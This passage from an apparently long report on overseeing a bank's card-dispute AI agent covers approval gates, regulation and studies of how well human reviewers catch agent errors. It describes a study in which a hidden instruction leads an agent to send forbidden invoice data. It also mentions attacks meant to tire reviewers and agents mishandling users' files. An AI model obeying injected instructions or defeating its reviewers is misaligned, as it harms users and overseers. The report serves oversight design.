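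Card companies in Singapore are testing a more permissive approach. Visa's programme lets 13 banks and fintech firms, including DBS, OCBC and UOB, test payments started by customers' agents in a controlled environment. Mastercard has completed its first live payment of this kind in Singapore with DBS and UOB. Singapore also plans a "know your agent" protocol, a name that echoes the "know your customer" checks banks make before they open an account. To be useful to a bank, the protocol would have to link an agent to a verified customer and show what the customer has authorised it to do.

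The first effect on the dispute agent may be more claims, since a customer's agent can file fifty in a minute at almost no cost to her. The bank's cap should therefore apply to each customer, however many agents or sessions she uses. The bank's agent should treat anything the customer's agent writes as evidence, never as instructions.

Customers will also dispute purchases that their own agents made. Suppose a customer tells her agent to buy headphones for under $200, and it spends $180 on a pair she doesn't want. Under Regulation Z, whether a card charge was unauthorised depends partly on whether the person who made it had the cardholder's authority. She gave her agent authority to buy headphones, so the charge may well be valid. If she had asked it only to compare prices, the charge could be unauthorised. The transaction record looks the same in both cases, so the bank needs her instructions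 to the agent in the claim file, and a claim without them should go to a specialist.

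## Where human sign-off should sit

The wrongful refusal of the customer with two hotel rooms passed every action check, but a person reading her file might have caught it. People can approve single actions like that refusal before they take effect. They can also approve the agent itself, by agreeing to its job, its release or an increase in its authority. An approval of the dispute agent may cover 730,000 claims a year, and the signer can spend weeks reviewing the evidence, whereas someone approving a single refusal has a few minutes and one file.

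### Approving the agent

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests that a bank could name accountable executives and use-case owners and require approval at "meaningful lifecycle gates". A gate is a point where work stops until a named person agrees that it can continue. The invented bank has gates for the risk tier, the release, each increase in authority and any material change.

| Gate | Who signs | What they must have seen | What they answer for |
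|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tier | Head of card disputes signs the inventory entry; a validator signs the tier | The login's actual permissions and a separate rating for each kind of harm | The owner, that the entry is true; the validator, that the tier follows from it |
| Release to the approval pilot | Validators | Results on 3,000 test claims and 3,000 live claims, every open finding, and a successful test of the off switch | The evidence meets the conditions the bank set in advance |
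| Wider authority | Chief risk officer, if validators agree | Reviewed live claims, complaints after a billing cycle, and the number of specialists who could take over | The bank's decision to accept the remaining risk |
| Material change | A validator decides whether the change is material; whoever signed for the agent's current stage approves its return | What changed, and the results of new tests | Evidence from before the change still applies, or the bank has replaced it |

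Validators can sign off on the pilot release on their own because a specialist still approves every action the agent takes. Once the agent acts without that approval, some of its errors will reach customers, and an executive should decide whether to accept that. The chief risk officer signs for this wider authority, but the head of card disputes still answers for the agent's daily results. Otherwise, nobody close to the work would have a reason to look for problems.

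The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published draft sound practices for AI in June 2026. It says it is essential to keep testing, risk management and audit separate from development. It also describes banks that "certify" an agent, meaning they review it once, approve it within defined boundaries and then reuse it in several jobs. This saves work, but a certificate can't replace the release gate. An agent certified to read receipts might be harmless in an expenses tool but cause wrongful refusals when used in disputes.

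### Personal accountability in the UK

In the UK, a person who signs off at one of these gates may be personally liable for what follows. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the FCA and the PRA can act against a senior manager who fails to take such steps. The regulator must show that the manager fell short, not just that a breach occurred. Penalties include fines and bans.

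An executive who signs off a release can be fined personally for not getting enough assurance first. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the platform. An executive who released an agent because the provider of its base model reported good test results would be in a similar position.

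Suppose the invented bank ran its dispute agent in the UK. The head of card disputes would probably be too junior to count as a senior manager, so the executive above her would be responsible for the activity. That executive should therefore also sign off on any increase in the agent's authority, alongside the chief risk officer. If the agent refused valid claims for a month, the FCA could ask each of them what she knew and did about it. A good answer would include the validation report she read, the condition she imposed on foreign-currency claims and the date she acted on the first warning.

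Nobody has settled how much checking is enough. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*. In April the FCA confirmed reforms to the senior managers regime that reduce paperwork but preserve individual accountability, according to Katten's *Streamlining Senior Manager Accountability*.

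In July, the FCA published *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance. No participating firm argued for changing the accountability model, but many wanted to know how to comply as their use of AI evolved, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). CMS's *The Mills Review* also lists the meaning of "reasonable steps" as an open question.

The FCA followed with examples of good and poor practice in October. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, wrote that they shed little light on what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). In late November the FCA added a page for firms that develop or deploy agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).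 Senior managers therefore know that they answer for the agent, but not how many test claims or reviewed decisions would count as reasonable.

### Three positions for single actions

For a single action, the bank can have a person approve it beforehand, supervise it live or review it afterwards. The OCC would let a bank adjust human involvement based on factors such as the action's consequences and reversibility, and the agent's autonomy and operating volume. Speed also matters, because people can't supervise an agent that acts too fast for them to follow.

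| | Approval before action | Live supervision | After-the-fact review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Serious even for one action | Builds up during the work | Small for each action |
| Reversibility | Hard or impossible to undo | A person can halt it partway | Staff can undo most of it |
| Speed | The action can wait for minutes or hours | Slow enough to follow | Any |
| Volume | As many as reviewers can read properly | A few tasks for each supervisor | Any, if staff review a sample |

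Live supervision doesn't suit the dispute agent well, because each run takes nine seconds and a specialist needs five minutes to read a proposal with its evidence. She can still watch totals, such as credits per hour or refusals per merchant, and stop the agent when one looks wrong. An agent that negotiates a repayment plan over a twenty-minute chat would be easier to supervise, because an employee could read along and step in before the customer agrees to anything.

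A higher volume of agent actions makes human approval more expensive, but it also means one fault can harm more people. High volume alone is therefore a poor reason to remove reviewers.

Official texts divide the human role more finely. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) describes the review's five levels, from "operator", where AI helps on request, to "observer", where AI carries out approved actions and a person monitors it. The law firm Freshfields (2026) counts six forms of oversight in the FSB's draft. One lets a customer contest the result, so a person gets involved only after the decision, and only if someone asks. This can be useful for refusals, because the customer may know something that isn't in the file.

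### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the digital and media industries, gives more detailed advice on where approvals belong. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) collects good practice for organisations in every industry and sets no binding rules. It suggests requiring a person's approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

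- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or doing something that may create legal liability;
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job;
- limits that users set for themselves, such as purchases above a chosen amount.

IMDA doesn't intend for a specialist to approve all 2,000 claims a day, although the second item, read literally, would require that because it covers every letter and credit the dispute agent produces. IMDA says continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. One of its four levels of human involvement requires approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount, which the bank still has to choose.

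IMDA also says the request should be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. For the hotel refusal, a specialist would need the amount, the merchant's reply, both booking numbers and the legal deadline. A request that left out the booking numbers would be easier to read but would hide the error. For complex work, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it, and for high-risk actions it suggests asking for a written reason. If no reviewer is available, the action should not go ahead. For a dispute, this has to mean the claim stays open.

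One case study in the framework shows the positions used together. Dayos, a software company, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Example | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password reset | The requester confirms the fix, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
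| 30% | Correcting a link between two systems | An engineer approves the agent's proposed fix |
| 10% | Changing security settings | People do the work without the agent |

This account comes from Dayos itself, and a failed password reset is easier to fix than a failed payment. Dayos's treatment of the last group would still suit a bank. If an action is too dangerous to take without review and nobody can review it properly, the agent shouldn't be able to take it.

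Another case study shows how approving a command can give an agent lasting authority. In Tencent's coding agent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can last permanently for a project. An engineer who grants permanent permission widens the agent's authority without any of the evidence that a lifecycle gate requires. Tencent can ask for fresh approval if a later command looks suspicious. A bank could avoid this problem by letting specialists approve only single actions and sending requests for standing permission to whoever signs off on wider authority.

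### A rule for approval in advance

A bank can turn consequence, reversibility and volume into a rule by comparing the loss a review prevents with its cost. Four quantities describe a proposed action:

- q is the chance that the action is wrong;
- d is the share of wrong actions that reviewers stop;
- L is the loss if a wrong action stands;
- c is the cost of one review.

Without review, the expected loss is q × L. With review, only the errors that reviewers miss cause a loss, so the expected loss falls to q × (1 − d) × L. The review saves the difference, and the bank should require approval in advance when

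q × d × L > c

or, equivalently, when L > c / (q × d).

US negligence law contains a similar test. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The approval rule also includes d, because review prevents harm only when the reviewer stops errors.

If a review takes five minutes and a specialist costs $48 an hour, c is $4. The thresholds below use assumed values for q and d.

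| Case | q | d | Approve in advance if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | 2% | 60% | $333 |
| Hard claim | 10% | 60% | $67 |
| Ordinary claim, weaker review | 2% | 30% | $667 |
| Hard claim, weaker review | 10% | 30% | $133 |

The assumed 2% error rate includes ordinary errors, so it's compatible with a serious error rate below 0.1%. If reviewers stop half as many errors, the threshold doubles. A bank that finds that its reviewers miss many errors should send them fewer, larger cases, or improve the review before relying on it.

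The loss is usually smaller than the amount in dispute. In the earlier example, the bank undid 40% of the harm from wrong credits, so a wrong $500 credit costs it $300. This is below the $333 threshold, so no ordinary credit within the agent's limit needs approval on financial grounds alone. On the same basis, credits for hard claims need approval above about $111.

Approving all 2,000 claims would take about 167 staff hours a day, the work of 21 people, and cost $8,000. Each review would cost $4 and save about 86 cents on an average credit of $120. If one claim in ten is hard, approving only those would take 17 hours. The bank has to identify the hard claims by features that software can check, such as a foreign currency or a merchant missing from the directory. The agent's stated confidence is a poor guide, since an agent that misreads a receipt may still report high confidence.

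The simple rule ignores the correct actions that reviewers block. If they wrongly block 1% of correct actions, and each mistake costs $100 in extra work and complaints, the average cost of a review rises by 98 cents. The threshold for an ordinary claim then rises from $333 to $415. The rule also compares approval only with no review. If staff could undo nearly all the harm afterwards, as with an unnecessary request for a document, making the customer wait for approval would gain little.

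### Where the rule fails

The rule works worst for refusals. Suppose the agent makes two serious errors a day, the most its tests allow, and both are among its roughly 800 refusals. Then q is 0.25%, and approval is worth its cost only if a wrongful refusal costs more than $2,667. The average claim is $120, so almost no refusals would go to a reviewer under the rule, even though wrongful refusals are the reason the agent is in the high risk tier.

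Adding the expected fine to L would not fix this, because Regulation Z requires a reasonable investigation however little a breach would cost. Doing so would also put a price on breaking the law. The Mills Review, in a passage that A&O Shearman quotes, warns against "internalising regulatory sanctions as a priced risk rather than a constraint". The review presents personal accountability as a safeguard, because a firm can budget for a fine more easily than an executive can accept a ban.

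A customer's right to a human decision has the same effect, because a low error rate doesn't cancel that right. A bank can use the rule to help allocate reviewers' time only after it has set aside the cases in which the law requires a human decision.

Dollar amounts also measure some harms badly. Losing $60 can mean a missed electricity payment for one customer and little to another, yet the rule gives both losses the same low priority. A leaked bank statement may cost the bank nothing but let a violent former partner find out where a customer now shops. The bank should use permissions to prevent disclosures rather than rely on an estimate of their dollar cost.

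Finally, the rule treats each claim as separate, so it undervalues a review that exposes a shared fault. Suppose the agent starts to misread one merchant's records and gets every claim about that merchant wrong. If specialists review every action and independently stop 60% of the errors, they have a 97% chance of stopping at least one by the fourth wrong claim (1 − 0.4⁴). If they review only a 5% sample, each wrong claim has a 3% chance of discovery, and the chance of finding at least one reaches 95% only after about 100 wrong claims. The bank can halt the agent after the first discovery, so an earlier discovery prevents more errors.

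This is a reason to add review after a release or a change, when new shared faults are most likely. The extra review doesn't help if the specialists have the same fault as the agent, for example because both follow the same incorrect manual.

For refusals, the bank could have specialists approve all 800 a day, which would take 67 hours, the work of about eight people. It could instead let refused customers ask a specialist to decide their claims again. If one in ten did, this would take 20 hours a day at fifteen minutes each, but it would miss customers who give up, so the bank also needs to review a random sample of uncontested refusals. Having specialists approve every refusal is reasonable while the agent is new, and the bank should keep doing so if the sample finds wrongful refusals.

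### Laws that require a person

Some laws limit fully automated decisions, regardless of a bank's own rules for sign-off. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If the invented bank's lending agent served customers in the EU, its refusals would clearly qualify. Whether refusing a $180 dispute would qualify is less certain, because the regulation doesn't define how significant an effect must be.

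The right has exceptions. A firm may automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the customer, if a law authorises it with safeguards, or if the customer explicitly consents. If the firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let the customer obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. In those cases, a person needs to intervene only after the decision, if the customer asks.

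A firm can't avoid Article 22 just by placing an employee between the software and the customer. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a loan applicant whom a lender had turned down after a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left with no one to explain the score, because the bureau could claim it made no decision and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

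The judgment concerned a score from another company, not an agent inside the bank, but its reasoning casts doubt on whether token approvals count as human decisions. If a loan officer spends twenty seconds on each refusal the lending agent proposes and accepts nearly all of them, a customer could argue that the agent made the decision. European data protection authorities already say that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

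In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting firms rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. The same year, the UK replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that permit most significant automated decisions if the firm offers safeguards, including human intervention.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Another article requires the firm using the system to assign this oversight to trained people with the authority to carry it out. These duties would apply to the consumer-lending agent but probably not to the dispute agent. Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. The Act requires advance confirmation only for certain systems that identify people from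 biometric data, where two people must separately verify a match.

US securities rules require human approval before some actions and allow review after others. Under FINRA's rules, a qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, must generally approve a written message before a broker sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages to 25 or fewer are correspondence, which the broker must supervise but need not approve one by one. An agent's individual answers to clients can therefore be reviewed afterwards, but if it sends the same fund recommendation to 26 of them, a principal must normally approve the text first. Brokers also need procedures for a principal to review their securities transactions, which can be risk-based.

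For orders that go straight to an exchange, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires automated limits instead. Its market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits before they reach the market. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody could have approved those orders one at a time, but an enforced cap on the firm's total position could have stopped them. The SEC later penalised Knight for inadequate controls.

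### A person on every decision, or enforced limits

Supporters of human approval argue that people should make every consequential decision because rules cover only situations someone has foreseen. A specialist can doubt an explanation or make an exception for a customer in difficulty. A named person can also explain the decision to the customer and answer for it. The FSB cites fully automated decision-making in critical business areas as an example of what a board might prohibit.

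Approving decisions may also help specialists keep their skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI is now taking over that practice. This is a stronger reason to let specialists decide some whole cases from the start than to have them approve hundreds of finished proposals. The invented bank needs specialists who can decide whole cases anyway, because they take over the queue if it switches the agent off.

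Supporters of enforced limits reply that human approval can't keep up with agents. An agent can take hundreds of actions in one task, so the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning says that reviewing each one is impossible, but that reviewing none may be negligent in some contexts. Baker McKenzie (2026) similarly describes Singapore's SAFR framework as a way to enforce governance at the speed and volume of agents' actions, although SAFR still sends some actions to a person. Supporters argue that a cap that software applies to every payment protects customers better than a tired reviewer who approves almost everything, and spares the reviewer blame for errors she had no real chance to catch.

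The UK's FCA has also recently called for clear limits on agents to protect consumers, as O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. It is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale, according to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. Neither point rules out human approval. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, would rather leave the choice to the industry, and asked the FSB not to let its sound practices become prescriptive rules.

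Whether approval is practical depends on the job. If every dispute needed approval, the invented bank would need 21 reviewers. It would need 63 specialists without the agent, so it would still save money. A payment company that handles ten million transactions a day would need more than 800,000 hours of review daily to approve them all. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where clients' wealth came from. According to IMDA, employees validate and approve every memo. A private bank has few enough new clients to do this, and a wrong memo could let in laundered money.

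The case for enforced limits is strongest where software can detect the harm, such as an oversized credit or a runaway series of orders. It is much weaker for wrongful refusals, because a cap cannot test whether the agent understood the evidence. People can judge that, but a reviewer's approval adds protection only if the reviewer would have stopped a wrong action. A bank that cites human approval as a control should therefore measure d with its own reviewers, on cases where it already knows the right answer.

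## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's errors

A bank can't tell from its reviewers' approval rates how many wrong actions they stop. If a disputes specialist reads 1,000 of the invented bank's proposals, 20 of which are wrong, and rejects exactly those 20, she approves 98%. A colleague who rejects 20 at random also approves 98%, but he will usually catch none of the wrong ones. An approval rate of 100% could mean either that the reviewer reads nothing or that the agent made no mistakes.

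### People approving agents' actions

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions that an agent proposed. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the proposals broke a restriction the user had set. In the paper's main example, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look normal.

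Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

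Reviewers caught 45% of forbidden actions with an ordinary prompt and 76% with the best screen. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. The further gain from the statement of combined effect could be due to chance, and it disappeared when a violation depended on several linked steps.

The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, so the percentages don't transfer to a bank's staff. A disputes specialist knows her subject better, but far fewer than half of the proposals she reviews contain errors. The finding about missing facts is more likely to apply to her, because even a careful specialist can't catch the hotel error if her screen doesn't show the second booking.

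### Lending and hiring with AI advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the results. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job. Some worked alone, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants who had AI advice which AI it came from.

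Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women, whereas those with the generic AI favoured men. But even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. So frequent overrides are no better evidence of good review than frequent approvals.

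The stakes were a few euros, and "creditworthiness" meant how much an applicant had repaid in a game. Data from real lending are more favourable to reviewers. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 small-business loans that 24 loan officers at a Chinese lender approved in 2024. An AI model recommended the terms, and an officer interviewed the borrower for about half an hour before deciding. The loans earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan each, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's terms. The officers' decisions nevertheless reduced the value of about 43% of the loans.

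The average gain is weak evidence that officers caught errors. Officers lent more than the AI recommended, and differences in loan size explain most of the differences in profit. The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have defaulted equally often under the AI's terms. The variation between loans is more informative, since officers added more value when they recorded facts the model lacked, such as family support for the borrower or the reason for a lawsuit.

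*Second Opinions* also found that human reviewers can add information. At LendingClub, a US lender that picked some borrowers at random for human verification, reviewers' changes to interest rates predicted defaults beyond what the AI had predicted. But human judgement does not always help. In a randomised experiment on car loans, *Rise of the Machines* found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits than human underwriting, and the gap was largest for complex loans.

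In another field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) found that loan evaluators and an algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone. Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gains came from a few well-chosen corrections and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators chose best when the algorithm's stated reasons contradicted each other.

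### Fraud and money-laundering alerts

The closest task to reviewing card disputes is detecting card fraud. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), three professional analysts reviewed real transactions from an online retailer, 500 for each version of the screen. About 15% were fraudulent. With the transaction data alone, the analysts identified 49% of the frauds and took 79 seconds per decision. Adding a model's risk score cut the time to 51 seconds but left detection at 49%.

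The researchers then added explanations of the score. Decisions slowed to between 58 and 67 seconds, and the analysts detected between 38% and 41% of the frauds. The drop in detection could be chance, since each version had only about 75 frauds, but there is no evidence that the explanations helped. The analysts still felt more confident in their decisions. Explanations built from irrelevant details, such as the seconds in a timestamp, led to similar decisions, although the analysts could tell that these explanations were poor.

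Money-laundering studies mostly do not measure how often staff notice that the AI is wrong, and the two described below did not. Over 90% of alerts are false according to *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), so banks want to spend less of their analysts' time on them. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who pass on criminals' money through their accounts. In its first month of live use with three analysts, the share of alerts worth pursuing rose from 61% to over 89%. Bagashvili (2025), in *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, compared AI-assisted and manual work by 52 employees of a Georgian bank on speed, accuracy and confidence.

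### Pooled results since 2024

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination gained 0.46 standard deviations when people were better and lost 0.54 when the AI was better.

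Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. People working with AI did better when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation.

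These averages mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they don't give a detection rate, but they show that adding a reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose the dispute agent gets 2% of claims wrong, and reviewers correct 60% of those errors but also reverse 1% of the right decisions. The error rate is then 0.8% + 0.98%, or about 1.8%. If they reverse 2% of the right decisions, it rises to about 2.8%, which is higher than the 2% without review. A rejected proposal should therefore go to another specialist for a fresh decision.

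### Why reviewers miss errors

The best-known reason reviewers miss errors is automation bias, or undue trust in the system. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong reading of a mammogram. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. People also reject good advice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study ignored advice that would have earned them more. General warnings to distrust the agent may therefore just lead reviewers to reject more of its correct output along with more of its errors.

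A reliable agent gives reviewers little reason to stay alert. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés with AI help. Those with the better AI read less carefully and performed worse. At the invented bank, a specialist who spends five minutes on each proposal can read 96 refusals a day. If two of the day's 800 refusals are serious errors, she sees one about every four working days. Experiments in which half the cases are wrong probably overstate how many of these errors she would catch.

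Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when they have many actions to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred, and argues that each referral uses up attention and pushes the reviewer towards approving everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries.

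Explanations can add to the problem by raising confidence without improving decisions, as they did for the fraud analysts. Hossain and colleagues cite a similar result for a display that helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but made them more confident when they were wrong. But Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that loan evaluators at an Asian microloan company improved when they had both explanations and plenty of information about the borrower. An explanation probably helps most when the reviewer can check it against something else, such as the merchant's own reply.

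### Measuring detection with planted errors

A bank can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by mixing known errors into their normal queue. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts this kind of test with a checklist that asks whether overseers have had training, know that they may trust the AI too much, and have a stop button. The checklist costs less than testing, but a reviewer could satisfy every item on it and never catch an error.

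The invented bank starts with old claims that two specialists have independently judged valid. It changes the names and dates and attaches a wrongful refusal, preferably one the agent produced in testing. Reviewers know that the bank plants errors but not which refusals are planted. If a reviewer approves a planted refusal, the software records the miss and sends nothing to any customer. If the bank plants eight refusals a day among 800 real ones, it has 100 results in about two and a half weeks.

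If reviewers catch 60 of the 100 planted errors, the standard error of the catch rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. At catch rates in that range, if the agent makes two serious errors a day, reviewers would miss an average of 0.6 to 1 of them. Under the rule for approval in advance, the threshold for an ordinary claim would be between $286 and $400. Planting 400 errors instead of 100 would halve the interval.

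The result for one reviewer is much less precise. If eight reviewers each see about 12 planted errors and one reviewer catches seven, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 28% to 85%, so the bank can't use these results to rank its reviewers.

The mix of errors matters as much as the number.

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the proposal, such as the wrong merchant | 40 | 38 | 95% |
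| Visible only by comparing two documents, such as the hotel bookings | 60 | 22 | 37% |

The overall catch rate of 60% is misleading here because action checks already stop many of the obvious errors. Most of the errors that reach a reviewer are like the hotel refusal, so the bank should expect its reviewers to catch closer to 37%. It should test its reviewers by planting the same mix of errors that gets past its other controls, and count the correct proposals they reject.

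Planting errors also changes the detection rate it is meant to measure. Adding eight planted errors to two real ones makes errors five times as common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. If the bank stops planting errors once it has its figure, detection may fall. The bank can avoid this by continuing to plant a small number of errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests using misses to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

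### Improving the review

Asking specialists to decide before they see the agent's answer should reduce undue trust in it. The evidence is indirect and comes from the radiologists' results, which show how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence an expert's judgement. A full decision takes fifteen minutes instead of five, so covering all 800 refusals this way would take 200 hours a day instead of 67. Covering a random tenth would take 20 hours a day and give specialists practice at deciding whole cases.

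A second reviewer is another option, but it helps only if most reviewers would get the case right. Adding specialists doesn't help if they all follow the same incorrect manual. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021), in *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting*, simulated votes using real workers' answers to a labelling task. On an item that 69% of workers got right, voting until one answer led by two votes raised accuracy to 87%. On an item that only 36% got right, the same procedure cut accuracy to 24%.

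Sending reviewers fewer cases helps if the bank picks the right ones, as seems to have happened with the money-mule system. But people don't always agree on which those are. Reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not agreed only moderately. Flagging a case as uncertain doesn't guarantee a better decision either. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a lender may still follow a flagged prediction uncritically, or may become nervous because of the flag and turn down a good applicant.

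Simpler advice can also help. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, ran a randomised experiment with 150 loan specialists. Those who saw only whether an AI score was above or below a well-chosen threshold were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the score itself, and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI. The specialists had no useful information beyond the AI's, so the experiment shows how to get people to use good advice but doesn't show how to help them catch the AI's errors.

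Evidence from real lending gives some support for limiting reviewers' workload. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value at peak hours and on working days around national holidays. A specialist who reviews 96 refusals a day has no time for breaks. If each specialist reviews for at most four hours a day, the bank needs about 17 reviewers for 800 refusals instead of eight. Nobody knows the right limit for card disputes, but the bank can look for it by comparing the share of errors reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who supervise coding agents, also advises managers to count supervision as work and leave time for it.

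Reviewers also need to be able to reject an agent's work without being penalized. At the Chinese lender, officers who lagged behind their colleagues in approved loans added less value. After the lender began counting loan quality in officers' evaluations in July 2024, the pressure to catch up did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the AI. The invented bank shouldn't reward specialists for speed or approvals. It also shouldn't reward them only for the errors they catch, because rejecting everything is the easiest way to catch every planted error.

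A bank can use a second model to select which refusals people review. Suppose it flags 80 of the 800, and those 80 include 80% of the wrongful ones. If specialists spend ten minutes on each and catch 75% of the errors they see, the bank stops 60% of all wrongful refusals (0.8 × 0.75). Reviewers who read everything and catch 60% of the errors would achieve the same result, but they would need 67 hours a day instead of 13. These figures are assumptions. A second model that shares the agent's base model may also miss the same errors, so staff still need to check some refusals that it didn't flag. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* similarly has a dedicated team evaluate the alerts that its model closes automatically.

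Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that traces where each file's contents came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 forbidden steps, and when it could block actions, it cut one agent's forbidden effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. This is good evidence for automatic checks on where data goes. The experiment didn't test harder judgments, such as whether a hotel's reply refers to the right booking.

### Keeping reviewers who miss errors

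Reviewers who miss 40% of errors or more may still be worth keeping. If their only purpose is to catch errors, that depends on how many they catch. If an agent makes two wrongful refusals a day, reviewers who catch 60% of them stop about 440 a year. Reviewers who catch 10% would stop about 70 for the same 67 hours of work a day, and the bank would probably protect more customers by spending that time on better tests.

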